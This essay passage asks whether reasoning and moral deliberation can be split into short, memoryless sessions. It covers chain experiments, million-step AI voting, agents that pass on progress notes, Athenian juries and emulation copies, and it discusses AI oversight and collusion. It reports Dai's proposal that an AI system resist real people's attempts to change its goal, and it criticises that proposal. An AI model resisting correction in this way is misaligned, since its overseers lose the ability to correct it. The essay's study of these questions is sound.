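The false claims that judges accepted would often have misled only someone who had not read the review. One was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, supported by quotations that called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The critic meant that they were immature adults. Details scattered through the review made this clear, but the opposing expert could not fit enough of them into a short quotation. In another case, a critic was glad that a film banned in China had reached audiences elsewhere because he cared about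 its artistic view of history. The false claim was that he was glad because of its political message. The judges did not notice that the evidence for this was missing, and the opposing expert could not show that it was missing by quoting the review.

True claims failed for a similar reason. A paragraph can make it obvious that a critic likes a film even though the critic never says so in any single sentence. Ought hoped that larger trees would capture such effects and eventually let people check claims about whole collections of books. The film-review experiment also gave the group a considerable advantage, because people who had read the entire review prepared every case. Ought's later work moved from human participants to tools for writing programs that combine many calls to a language model.

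### A better wheel that nobody understood

A chain of people can improve something even if none of them learns why it works. In 2019 Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and three colleagues published an experiment with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. Participants could slide a weight along each of the wheel's four spokes. The wheel's speed depended on how far the weights were from the axle and on the resulting position of its centre of mass.

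French university students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone after the first saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Part of each student's pay depended on how well the next one did. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth. The fastest possible speed was about 154, so the chains closed more than 70 percent of the gap between the first student's average and the maximum.

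After finishing, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth students 4.5, so understanding of the wheel had not improved, although the wheel itself had improved a great deal.

In another 14 chains, the students could also write down a theory for the next person. The wheels improved at about the same rate, and understanding still barely changed, although the last students in these chains did slightly better. Most of the theories were irrelevant or covered only one of the two causes of speed. Students who inherited a theory about one cause understood that cause better and the other worse, apparently because they tried only the kinds of wheel that fit the theory. A helper's explanatory notes could narrow the next helper's search in the same way.

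This result supports the idea that short sessions can produce capable groups. Yudkowsky's challenge assumes that a group cannot build on an idea its members do not understand, but these students built on one within 25 attempts. However, improving the wheel was much easier than inventing a new method for training neural networks, since only two properties mattered and most students had good instincts about where to put the weights. No participant made all 25 attempts alone, so the experiment also does not show that a chain matches one person with the same amount of time.

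The result is worrying for oversight. In Yudkowsky's view, members' good intentions protect a group only as far as the members understand what it is doing, and the students could not have explained why their wheels were fast. If the fastest wheel had also slowly damaged the track, a student who saw only two earlier designs and their speeds would have had little chance of noticing. Every student used the clock to decide which changes to keep, and a chain with a misleading clock would have followed it just as successfully. Christiano's argument, however, does not depend on what members understand. He wanted to keep harmful searches out of the group and have a smarter overseer look for bad side effects, but these chains had neither safeguard.

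### A million steps without an error

Researchers can run far longer chains with AI systems, because models are easy to copy and begin each task with no memory of the last. Early results were modest. EleutherAI, a research group, tested GPT-3, a 2020 language model, on nested sums such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. Working step by step raised its accuracy from 15 to 66 percent on the simplest sums and from 2 to 17 percent on the most deeply nested. On word problems with five possible answers, its accuracy stayed close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. Those problems required working out which calculation fit the story, and the worked examples often skipped that step.

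By 2025, dividing a task into short sessions could achieve much more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that attempted the whole puzzle in one go had begun to fail beyond about six discs. Meyerson and colleagues used a fresh call to a small, cheap model for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

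Several calls voted on every move, and a move won once it was *k* votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right move wins with probability

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

Suppose each vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Requiring a lead of one vote amounts to trusting the first answer, and the chance of getting through a million moves without an error is then practically zero. Requiring a lead of two raises that chance to about 35 percent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and their system solved the puzzle without an error.

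Very short sessions were essential to this result. If one call made 1,000 moves, the votes would have to agree on all 1,000, which would rarely happen. At an error rate of 1 percent per move, the solution would cost more than 10,000 times as much as it does with one move per call. The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from a model that had become confused. Discarding them mattered because some positions misled the model repeatedly (one move needed 18 rounds of voting), and voting works badly when errors occur together.

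Meyerson and colleagues also see a safety advantage. A model that handles one small step has little information about the world and little influence over it, so people can audit it more easily, and separate calls have less opportunity to collude. This is much closer to the original hope for short sessions than the wheel was. Anyone who knows the strategy can check any move, so dividing the work does not hide anything.

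The researchers supplied that strategy themselves. They distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (coming up with one), and their main experiment tested only execution. They also let models try to divide the problem on their own, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided at all.

### Agents that leave notes

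AI agents now also work in limited sessions on software projects, which have no fixed list of moves to follow. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at a time, called its context window, and a large project does not fit. *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, compares the problem to engineers working in shifts who each arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

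Anthropic's solution, as VentureBeat describes it, was to have one agent set up the project and another continue the work from session to session. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* surveys several projects of this kind from 2025 and 2026, which rely on task lists, progress files and quality checks. He thinks that someone could build a basic version in an evening, and that companies have mostly added reliability, security and scale. The relay players had started to work out the same methods when they crossed out dead ends and wrote down the next job.

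Fresh sessions can also improve results on work that would fit into a single session. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did better on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts on the web, when it could hand parts of a task to helpers with empty context windows. Its results were 2.8 percent better than in its best runs alone. The gain is small, but it is in the opposite direction from the relay's result.

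However, limits can change how a model works. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the earlier model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks prematurely as its context window filled up. The engineers dealt with this by clearing the window and starting again. They warn that such fixes are based on assumptions about a model's weaknesses, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve. A result about one model's sessions may therefore not apply to the next model.

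These projects partly resolve the doubt about catching up. A worker with no memory can continue a long task from good notes, provided that the worker can read quickly and the notes include the next step. But the projects relax one of the limits that were supposed to protect people, because all the sessions share the progress file as a memory. If one session writes a persuasive mistake into it, every later session may build on that mistake. A talk by Lance Martin, summarised in AI Engineer's *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026), lists independent verification and repairable memory among the needs of long-running agents. The Hanoi experiment left almost no room for a misleading argument, because each call passed on only a move and the position of the discs.

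### Questions without a check

The tasks in these experiments differ in how much the next worker has to know and in how a mistake comes to light.

| Task | What the next worker receives | What exposes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Relay programming | notes and code | the website rejects a wrong final answer |
| Wheel | two earlier wheels and their speeds | a measured speed after every attempt |
| Towers of Hanoi | the position and the last move | a vote on every move, and a known strategy |
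| Software agents | task lists, progress files and code | quality checks during the work |
| Whether to send settlement ships | helpers' answers and reasons | no agreed test |

Chains did best where workers needed little background and mistakes showed up quickly. Relay programming had a reliable check, but only at the end, so the 41 players learned that their answer was wrong without learning which line to change. The panel's question suits a chain even less. If a helper replies that humanity would lose "very little" by waiting, no outside test will show whether that answer is wrong or whether the next helper's is better.

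Voting is a poor substitute for such a check. Meyerson and colleagues require that the right answer to a step be likely and that no wrong answer be more likely. This condition fails when most people get a moral question wrong in the same way, and extra votes then only make the group more confident in the wrong answer.

A scholar who thinks about ethics for ten years also has no outside check, like Yudkowsky's Go player, which could judge its moves only by its own opinion. The scholar can at least return to an old premise and remember why it once seemed right. A chain of short sessions can do this only if its notes record the reasons as well as the conclusions. This makes the notes longer, so reading them takes up more of each session.

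Parts of the panel's question can be checked. Astronomers can calculate how much of space would become unreachable in a thousand years, and engineers can test whether a ship's air supply lasts. For the rest, the panel could collect cases on which almost everyone agrees and use them much as programmers use tests. For example, it could reject any plan that carries people off against their will. Developers already face a milder version of the panel's difficulty when agents produce work whose quality is a matter of judgment. InfoQ (2026) describes separate agents that plan, produce and evaluate such work, but people still have to set the criteria and calibrate the scoring. Those people need to see enough finished work to know what good work looks like, and the panel would have no finished settlements beyond Earth's reach to look at.

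## Could a society's moral reflection be run in short sessions?

Unlike the panel, a society that wants to work out its own values can't hire 20,000 helpers for an hour each and never see them again. The people doing the thinking are the people whose values are in question, and their lives continue after the hour ends.

In Christiano's amplification, the overseer and the user are different people. He pictures the overseer as something like an engineer at Google, and the user as a visitor to Google's website. An organiser can give the engineer narrow tasks and replace her if her judgment fails, but nobody can take the visitor's place. Dai pointed out that in Christiano's earlier essay on corrigibility, the overseer and the user were the same person. They are also the same person in moral reflection.

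A fresh Hugh has no life between sessions, but a citizen who spends one hour a week in restricted sessions is awake for about 111 other hours, when anyone can try to change her mind. Citizens can also share what they saw in their sessions. If an organiser gave each page of the stranger's 40-page letter to a different resident of one village, the residents could put the letter back together over dinner. Forbidding them to discuss it would bring back the isolation that Dai thinks would harm their moral development.

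### Jurors for a day

Athenian law courts relied on one-day sessions, and Aristotle describes their precautions in *The Athenian Constitution*. Any citizen over thirty could be a juror if he had kept his civil rights and owed the state nothing. On the day of a trial, officials drew jurors by lot from each of the ten tribes. Each juror then drew a lettered counter that assigned him to a court, and an attendant gave him a staff in that court's colour so that he would stand out if he went to the wrong one. This was meant to stop anyone from packing a court with jurors of his choice. Lots also decided which magistrate presided, who ran the water-clock that timed the speeches, and who counted the votes.

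Most Athenian courts had 500 jurors, and the most important cases went to 1,500. To buy a majority of 500, a litigant would have had to bribe about 250 people without knowing before the day of the trial who they would be. Aristotle reports that a jury also took over decisions on plans for public buildings from the Council, a standing body of 500, because people thought the Council had shown favouritism.

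None of this protected jurors from a persuasive speech. All 500 heard both sides and then voted, and Aristotle mentions no period for discussion. The one-day limit also did not protect against opinions the jurors already held. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates tells his jurors that his accusers began slandering him when many of them were children, and that he has very little time to undo it. He adds that he could have convinced them if Athens, like some other cities, had spread capital trials over several days.

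### Officials who keep moving

Governments move officials between posts for a similar reason. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested whether this reduces bribery by having students play 30 rounds of a game as firms and public officials. In each round, a firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, an invented currency, and an official who accepted received three times the amount. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, and a favour, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30. The favour also cost each of the 16 other participants 3 talers. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose everything.

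Suppose a firm offers an official a bribe of 6 talers. She receives 18, and granting the favour costs her 6. If she doesn't expect to deal with this firm again, she does best to keep the money and decide honestly, but if they will meet in every round, the favour may earn her another 18 next time. Abbink compared pairs that stayed together with pairs that changed at random after each round. When partners changed, the average bribe fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and bribes distorted about two-thirds fewer decisions. The published version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), reaches the same conclusion.

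Firms still offered bribes in a third of the rounds with changing partners. Later experiments suggest that rotation affects officials more reliably than firms. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer distorted decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers than to regular partners.

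Rotating officials works against bribery because a briber has to trust the official to return the favor. Persuasion by argument doesn't depend on that trust and can succeed in a single meeting. A persuader who can change a stranger's mind in fifteen minutes may even benefit from rotation, since each new official hasn't heard the rebuttals. Rotation is more useful against a persuader who studies one person for years to learn what works on them. It also shares a drawback with short sessions, because each new official has to learn the job.

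### People who last an hour

Memory would be less of an obstacle if the participants were software. A whole brain emulation would be a program that mimics a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what an economy of such emulations might look like. "Spurs", copies made at the start of a working day that end or retire by its close, would do most of the work. Many of their tasks would take one subjective hour. Hanson, an economist, says in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that he is describing this world, not advocating it.

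Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested that an organisation could prevent value drift by saving an emulation in a well-tested state, running a copy for a short time, deleting it, and starting another from the same saved state. No copy would last long enough for its values to change much. Shulman recognised that this would preserve bad values as well as good ones, so it could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime. It would also preserve honest mistakes. For example, if the Athenians had staffed their courts with emulations saved in Aristotle's lifetime, those courts might still be enforcing slavery.

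Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that relying on short-lived copies of one mind could greatly reduce innovation, because there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes how an institution could still use reset copies to judge new situations. It could start several copies, inform each in a different way, let some advise on how to inform the others, and then have them discuss the decision. It may be a sign of trouble if the informed copies endorse something that less informed copies strongly reject. But this would also happen if an Athenian became an abolitionist after learning what slaves endured. An extremely cautious institution could block all reasoning that might change its values, which would end progress in philosophy.

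If a copy counts as a person, running Anna's tree once would create and end 88,573 people. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a similar case, in which a company has an emulation called Emma divide research problems among copies that exist just long enough to solve their part and report back. The paper argues that deleting the copies plausibly wrongs many distinct people, and that the company can't plead self-defence, because the copies pose no immediate threat. Death might even be worse for Emma than for a human, since she could otherwise have lived indefinitely.

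Other writers are less troubled by deletion. Hanson expects emulations to see an ended spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. Shulman notes that on some views of personal identity, deletion is no worse than forgetting a night of carousing. Holden Karnofsky writes in *What counts as death* that he would be fine with being vaporised if someone made a copy of him elsewhere. But that case is easier to accept, because the copy would remember his whole life, whereas nobody would remember the spur's hour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats what death means for such beings as an open question, and warns that intuitions about humans and animals could be badly misleading.

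This is very close to Dai's puzzle about shutting down a game whose creatures can be restored from a file. A society would have to settle one of its hardest moral questions before it could use these copies to think about the others. It could avoid ending the copies by retiring them to run at a slow speed, which Hanson expects to be very cheap. Asking for their consent would help less than it seems, because Shulman suggests that emulations could use psychological methods to make their copies more willing to sacrifice themselves. Using such methods would conflict with the aim of protecting people from manipulation.

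### Who writes the questions?

Even when the thinking is divided among thousands of people, very few people choose the questions. In the panel's tree, Anna alone sets the agenda. In Athens, the Assembly could vote only on matters that the Council had already considered and put on the agenda. To limit the Council's power, the Athenians chose its members by lot and let nobody serve more than twice.

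Suppose twelve considerations bear on the decision, six in favour of launching and six in favour of waiting, and Anna has time to ask about three. She can pick three that favour waiting, and every helper will answer honestly. If she picked at random, she would get three like that only one time in eleven. *Questions as cognitive filters* (2025) uses formal logic to argue more generally that people normally learn only what answers their own questions, so the outcome of a group's deliberation depends on how its members' lists of questions are combined.

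Whoever combines the answers has a similar power. Suppose that the ships should leave only if the voyage is safe and the passengers have freely agreed to go. Three helpers hold these opinions:

| | Is the voyage safe? | Have the passengers freely agreed? | Should the ships leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First helper | yes | yes | yes |
| Second helper | yes | no | no |
| Third helper | no | yes | no |
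| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If Anna asks about safety and agreement separately, she gets a majority for each and concludes that the ships should leave, even though a majority would say they should stay if she asked the whole question. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Short sessions hide it because no helper answers the whole question.

AI systems already combine people's opinions in experiments on public deliberation. The Habermas Machine (Tessler et al., 2024) writes statements of a group's common ground, which participants preferred to statements by human mediators. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that AI mediators can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, and that the remaining limit is how much people can read and write. That limit also makes it hard for participants to check whether the mediator's summary is fair. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) points out that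 this arrangement makes the mediator responsible for stating the group's position, and *Agora* (2026) describes concern about concentrating so much interpretive power in language models.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before the group sees them. This would catch some errors but give the facilitator much of the power. The panel might do better to appoint several people in Anna's position and have each divide the question independently. If they reached different conclusions, the panel would know that its answer depended on how someone had divided the question.

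### Obeying a conclusion nobody understands

Suppose the tree concludes that the ships must wait a thousand years, and nobody can explain why. People who had hoped to leave might reasonably ask why they should obey. Patients take medicines they don't understand because the medicines have worked for others, but the tree has no such record on moral questions.

A defender could appeal to fair procedure instead, since Athenian jurors' verdicts were binding even though they did not have to give reasons. But every juror had heard the whole case and knew what he was deciding, and nobody in Anna's tree is in that position.

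This lack of understanding also makes it impossible to check for corruption. If nobody can follow how the tree reached its conclusion, citizens who adopt it can't find out whether they would still accept it if they understood how it was reached.

The organiser could publish the record of every session. Citizens could then examine the reasoning, but they could also read the material that the organiser had cut up to protect the helpers, including the stranger's letter. If the organiser kept the record secret, citizens would have to obey without knowing the reasons.

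How much this matters depends on whether the recommended action can be reversed. A society might accept a temporary halt on the advice of a process whose reasoning it can't follow, because later generations can overrule that advice. It might still refuse to let the same process authorise anything permanent, such as sending out ships that can't be recalled.

### Protecting people without hurrying them

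Dai has proposed relying on idealized humans who would have as much time as they needed, such as a group of emulated people in a familiar and supportive virtual environment. Powerful outsiders couldn't manipulate them, and they would face strange new experiences only once they felt ready. An AI system's goal would be whatever these people would conclude after full reflection. Calculating this could require far too much computing power at first, so the system would begin by learning from real people and calculate the idealized conclusions when it could.

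One commenter objected that idealized humans would have the same weaknesses as anyone else and would behave better only because of their surroundings. If the emulations were inaccurate, they might judge worse than real people. Christiano mentioned that others had worried that idealized humans might conclude they were in a simulation and act differently, or might favour themselves over the real people they were supposed to represent. They could also talk one another into a mistake without outside influence.

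The proposal also makes the problem of authority worse. Dai thinks the AI system should protect itself from real people and resist their attempts to change its goal, because they might become corrupted without the system detecting it. That would be sensible if they had been corrupted, but the system would also resist people who had learned something important or who objected to being governed by the opinions of emulations.

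Christiano would leave the deliberation to living people and separate it from competition. At present, people have to compete for money and security while they work out what they value, and competition favours whatever beliefs help them win. If each person had a trustworthy AI system to earn money and provide protection, they could think slowly and decide later how to use what their systems had gained. Christiano thinks this may be easier than pausing all competition, which would mean halting any economic development that might give someone an advantage. But he doesn't expect complete separation, because people need to talk to one another to deliberate, and those conversations also let them manipulate one another.

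Dai replied that competition may have made good deliberation possible. In his view, the reasoning habits of the European Enlightenment spread largely because people were conquered, wanted to avoid conquest, or wanted to live as well as their rivals. Without that pressure, standards of argument might drift as fashions in clothing do, since people hold beliefs partly to signal something about themselves. Christiano agreed that competition is an important check and that losing it is frightening. But he saw little evidence that permanent decline would be widespread, and suggested keeping safer kinds of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

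They also disagreed about how much is at stake. Dai guessed that bad deliberation would destroy well over half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that it would destroy 10 percent through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10 percent through ones that are harder to avoid. Both estimates are far larger than the loss from waiting. Christiano estimated that each year of delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the value, so 10,000 years would lose a thousandth of 1 percent. Even so, he was not sure that humans in biological bodies would have even ten years to deliberate before events overtook them.

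### Short sessions for dangerous material

The panel could also use brief sessions to examine risky material and long ones to bring the results together. Hanson describes a "safe" that could help by returning only one bit of information, such as a yes or a no. An emulation could put copies of itself and a colleague in the safe, where its copy would reveal a secret to the colleague's copy. The safe would then return only whether the colleague's copy was persuaded. Hanson also imagines police spurs that search private records and report only violations of the law.

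For the stranger's letter, the design would have two groups. Readers would each spend an hour with the letter, answer yes or no to a few questions, and leave the project. Scholars would work together for years and see the answers but never the letter. They would have time to revisit old premises, connect distant considerations, and notice if the panel had asked the wrong question. The panel could set up several teams of scholars, each writing its own questions for the readers, to limit anyone's control over the framing.

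A letter that corrupted a reader could then change a yes to a no, but its argument could not reach the scholars. This protection weakens as the answers accumulate. A hundred yes-or-no answers can form about 10³⁰ patterns, the same figure that Christiano considered unsafe for random questions. An attacker would struggle to exploit these patterns because the scholars choose the questions. If readers could add a paragraph of explanation, the attacker would have much more room to influence the scholars.

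Human readers would still remember the letter and could repeat its argument to everyone they knew. Emulated readers would not have to leave the building, but the panel would have to decide what to do with them afterwards. The scholars could also drift during their years together, and comparing separate teams would reveal this only if they drifted in different directions. The scholars might also think of the most dangerous argument themselves.

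The design works best when the scholars need a fact from the letter, such as whether it reports a fault in the ships' air supply, and works badly when the letter's value lies in its argument. Suppose an enslaved man in Aristotle's Athens writes to explain why slavery is wrong. Readers who believe that some people are natural slaves report that his argument is bad, so the scholars never see it. Readers he convinces report that it is good, but they would say the same if he had manipulated them.

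To find out which has happened, the scholars could borrow from Dai's proposal and open the letter when they felt ready. One of them would read it, and colleagues who had not read it would question her over the following months and watch how her views changed. She would have to read the whole letter, and she would need far more than an hour.
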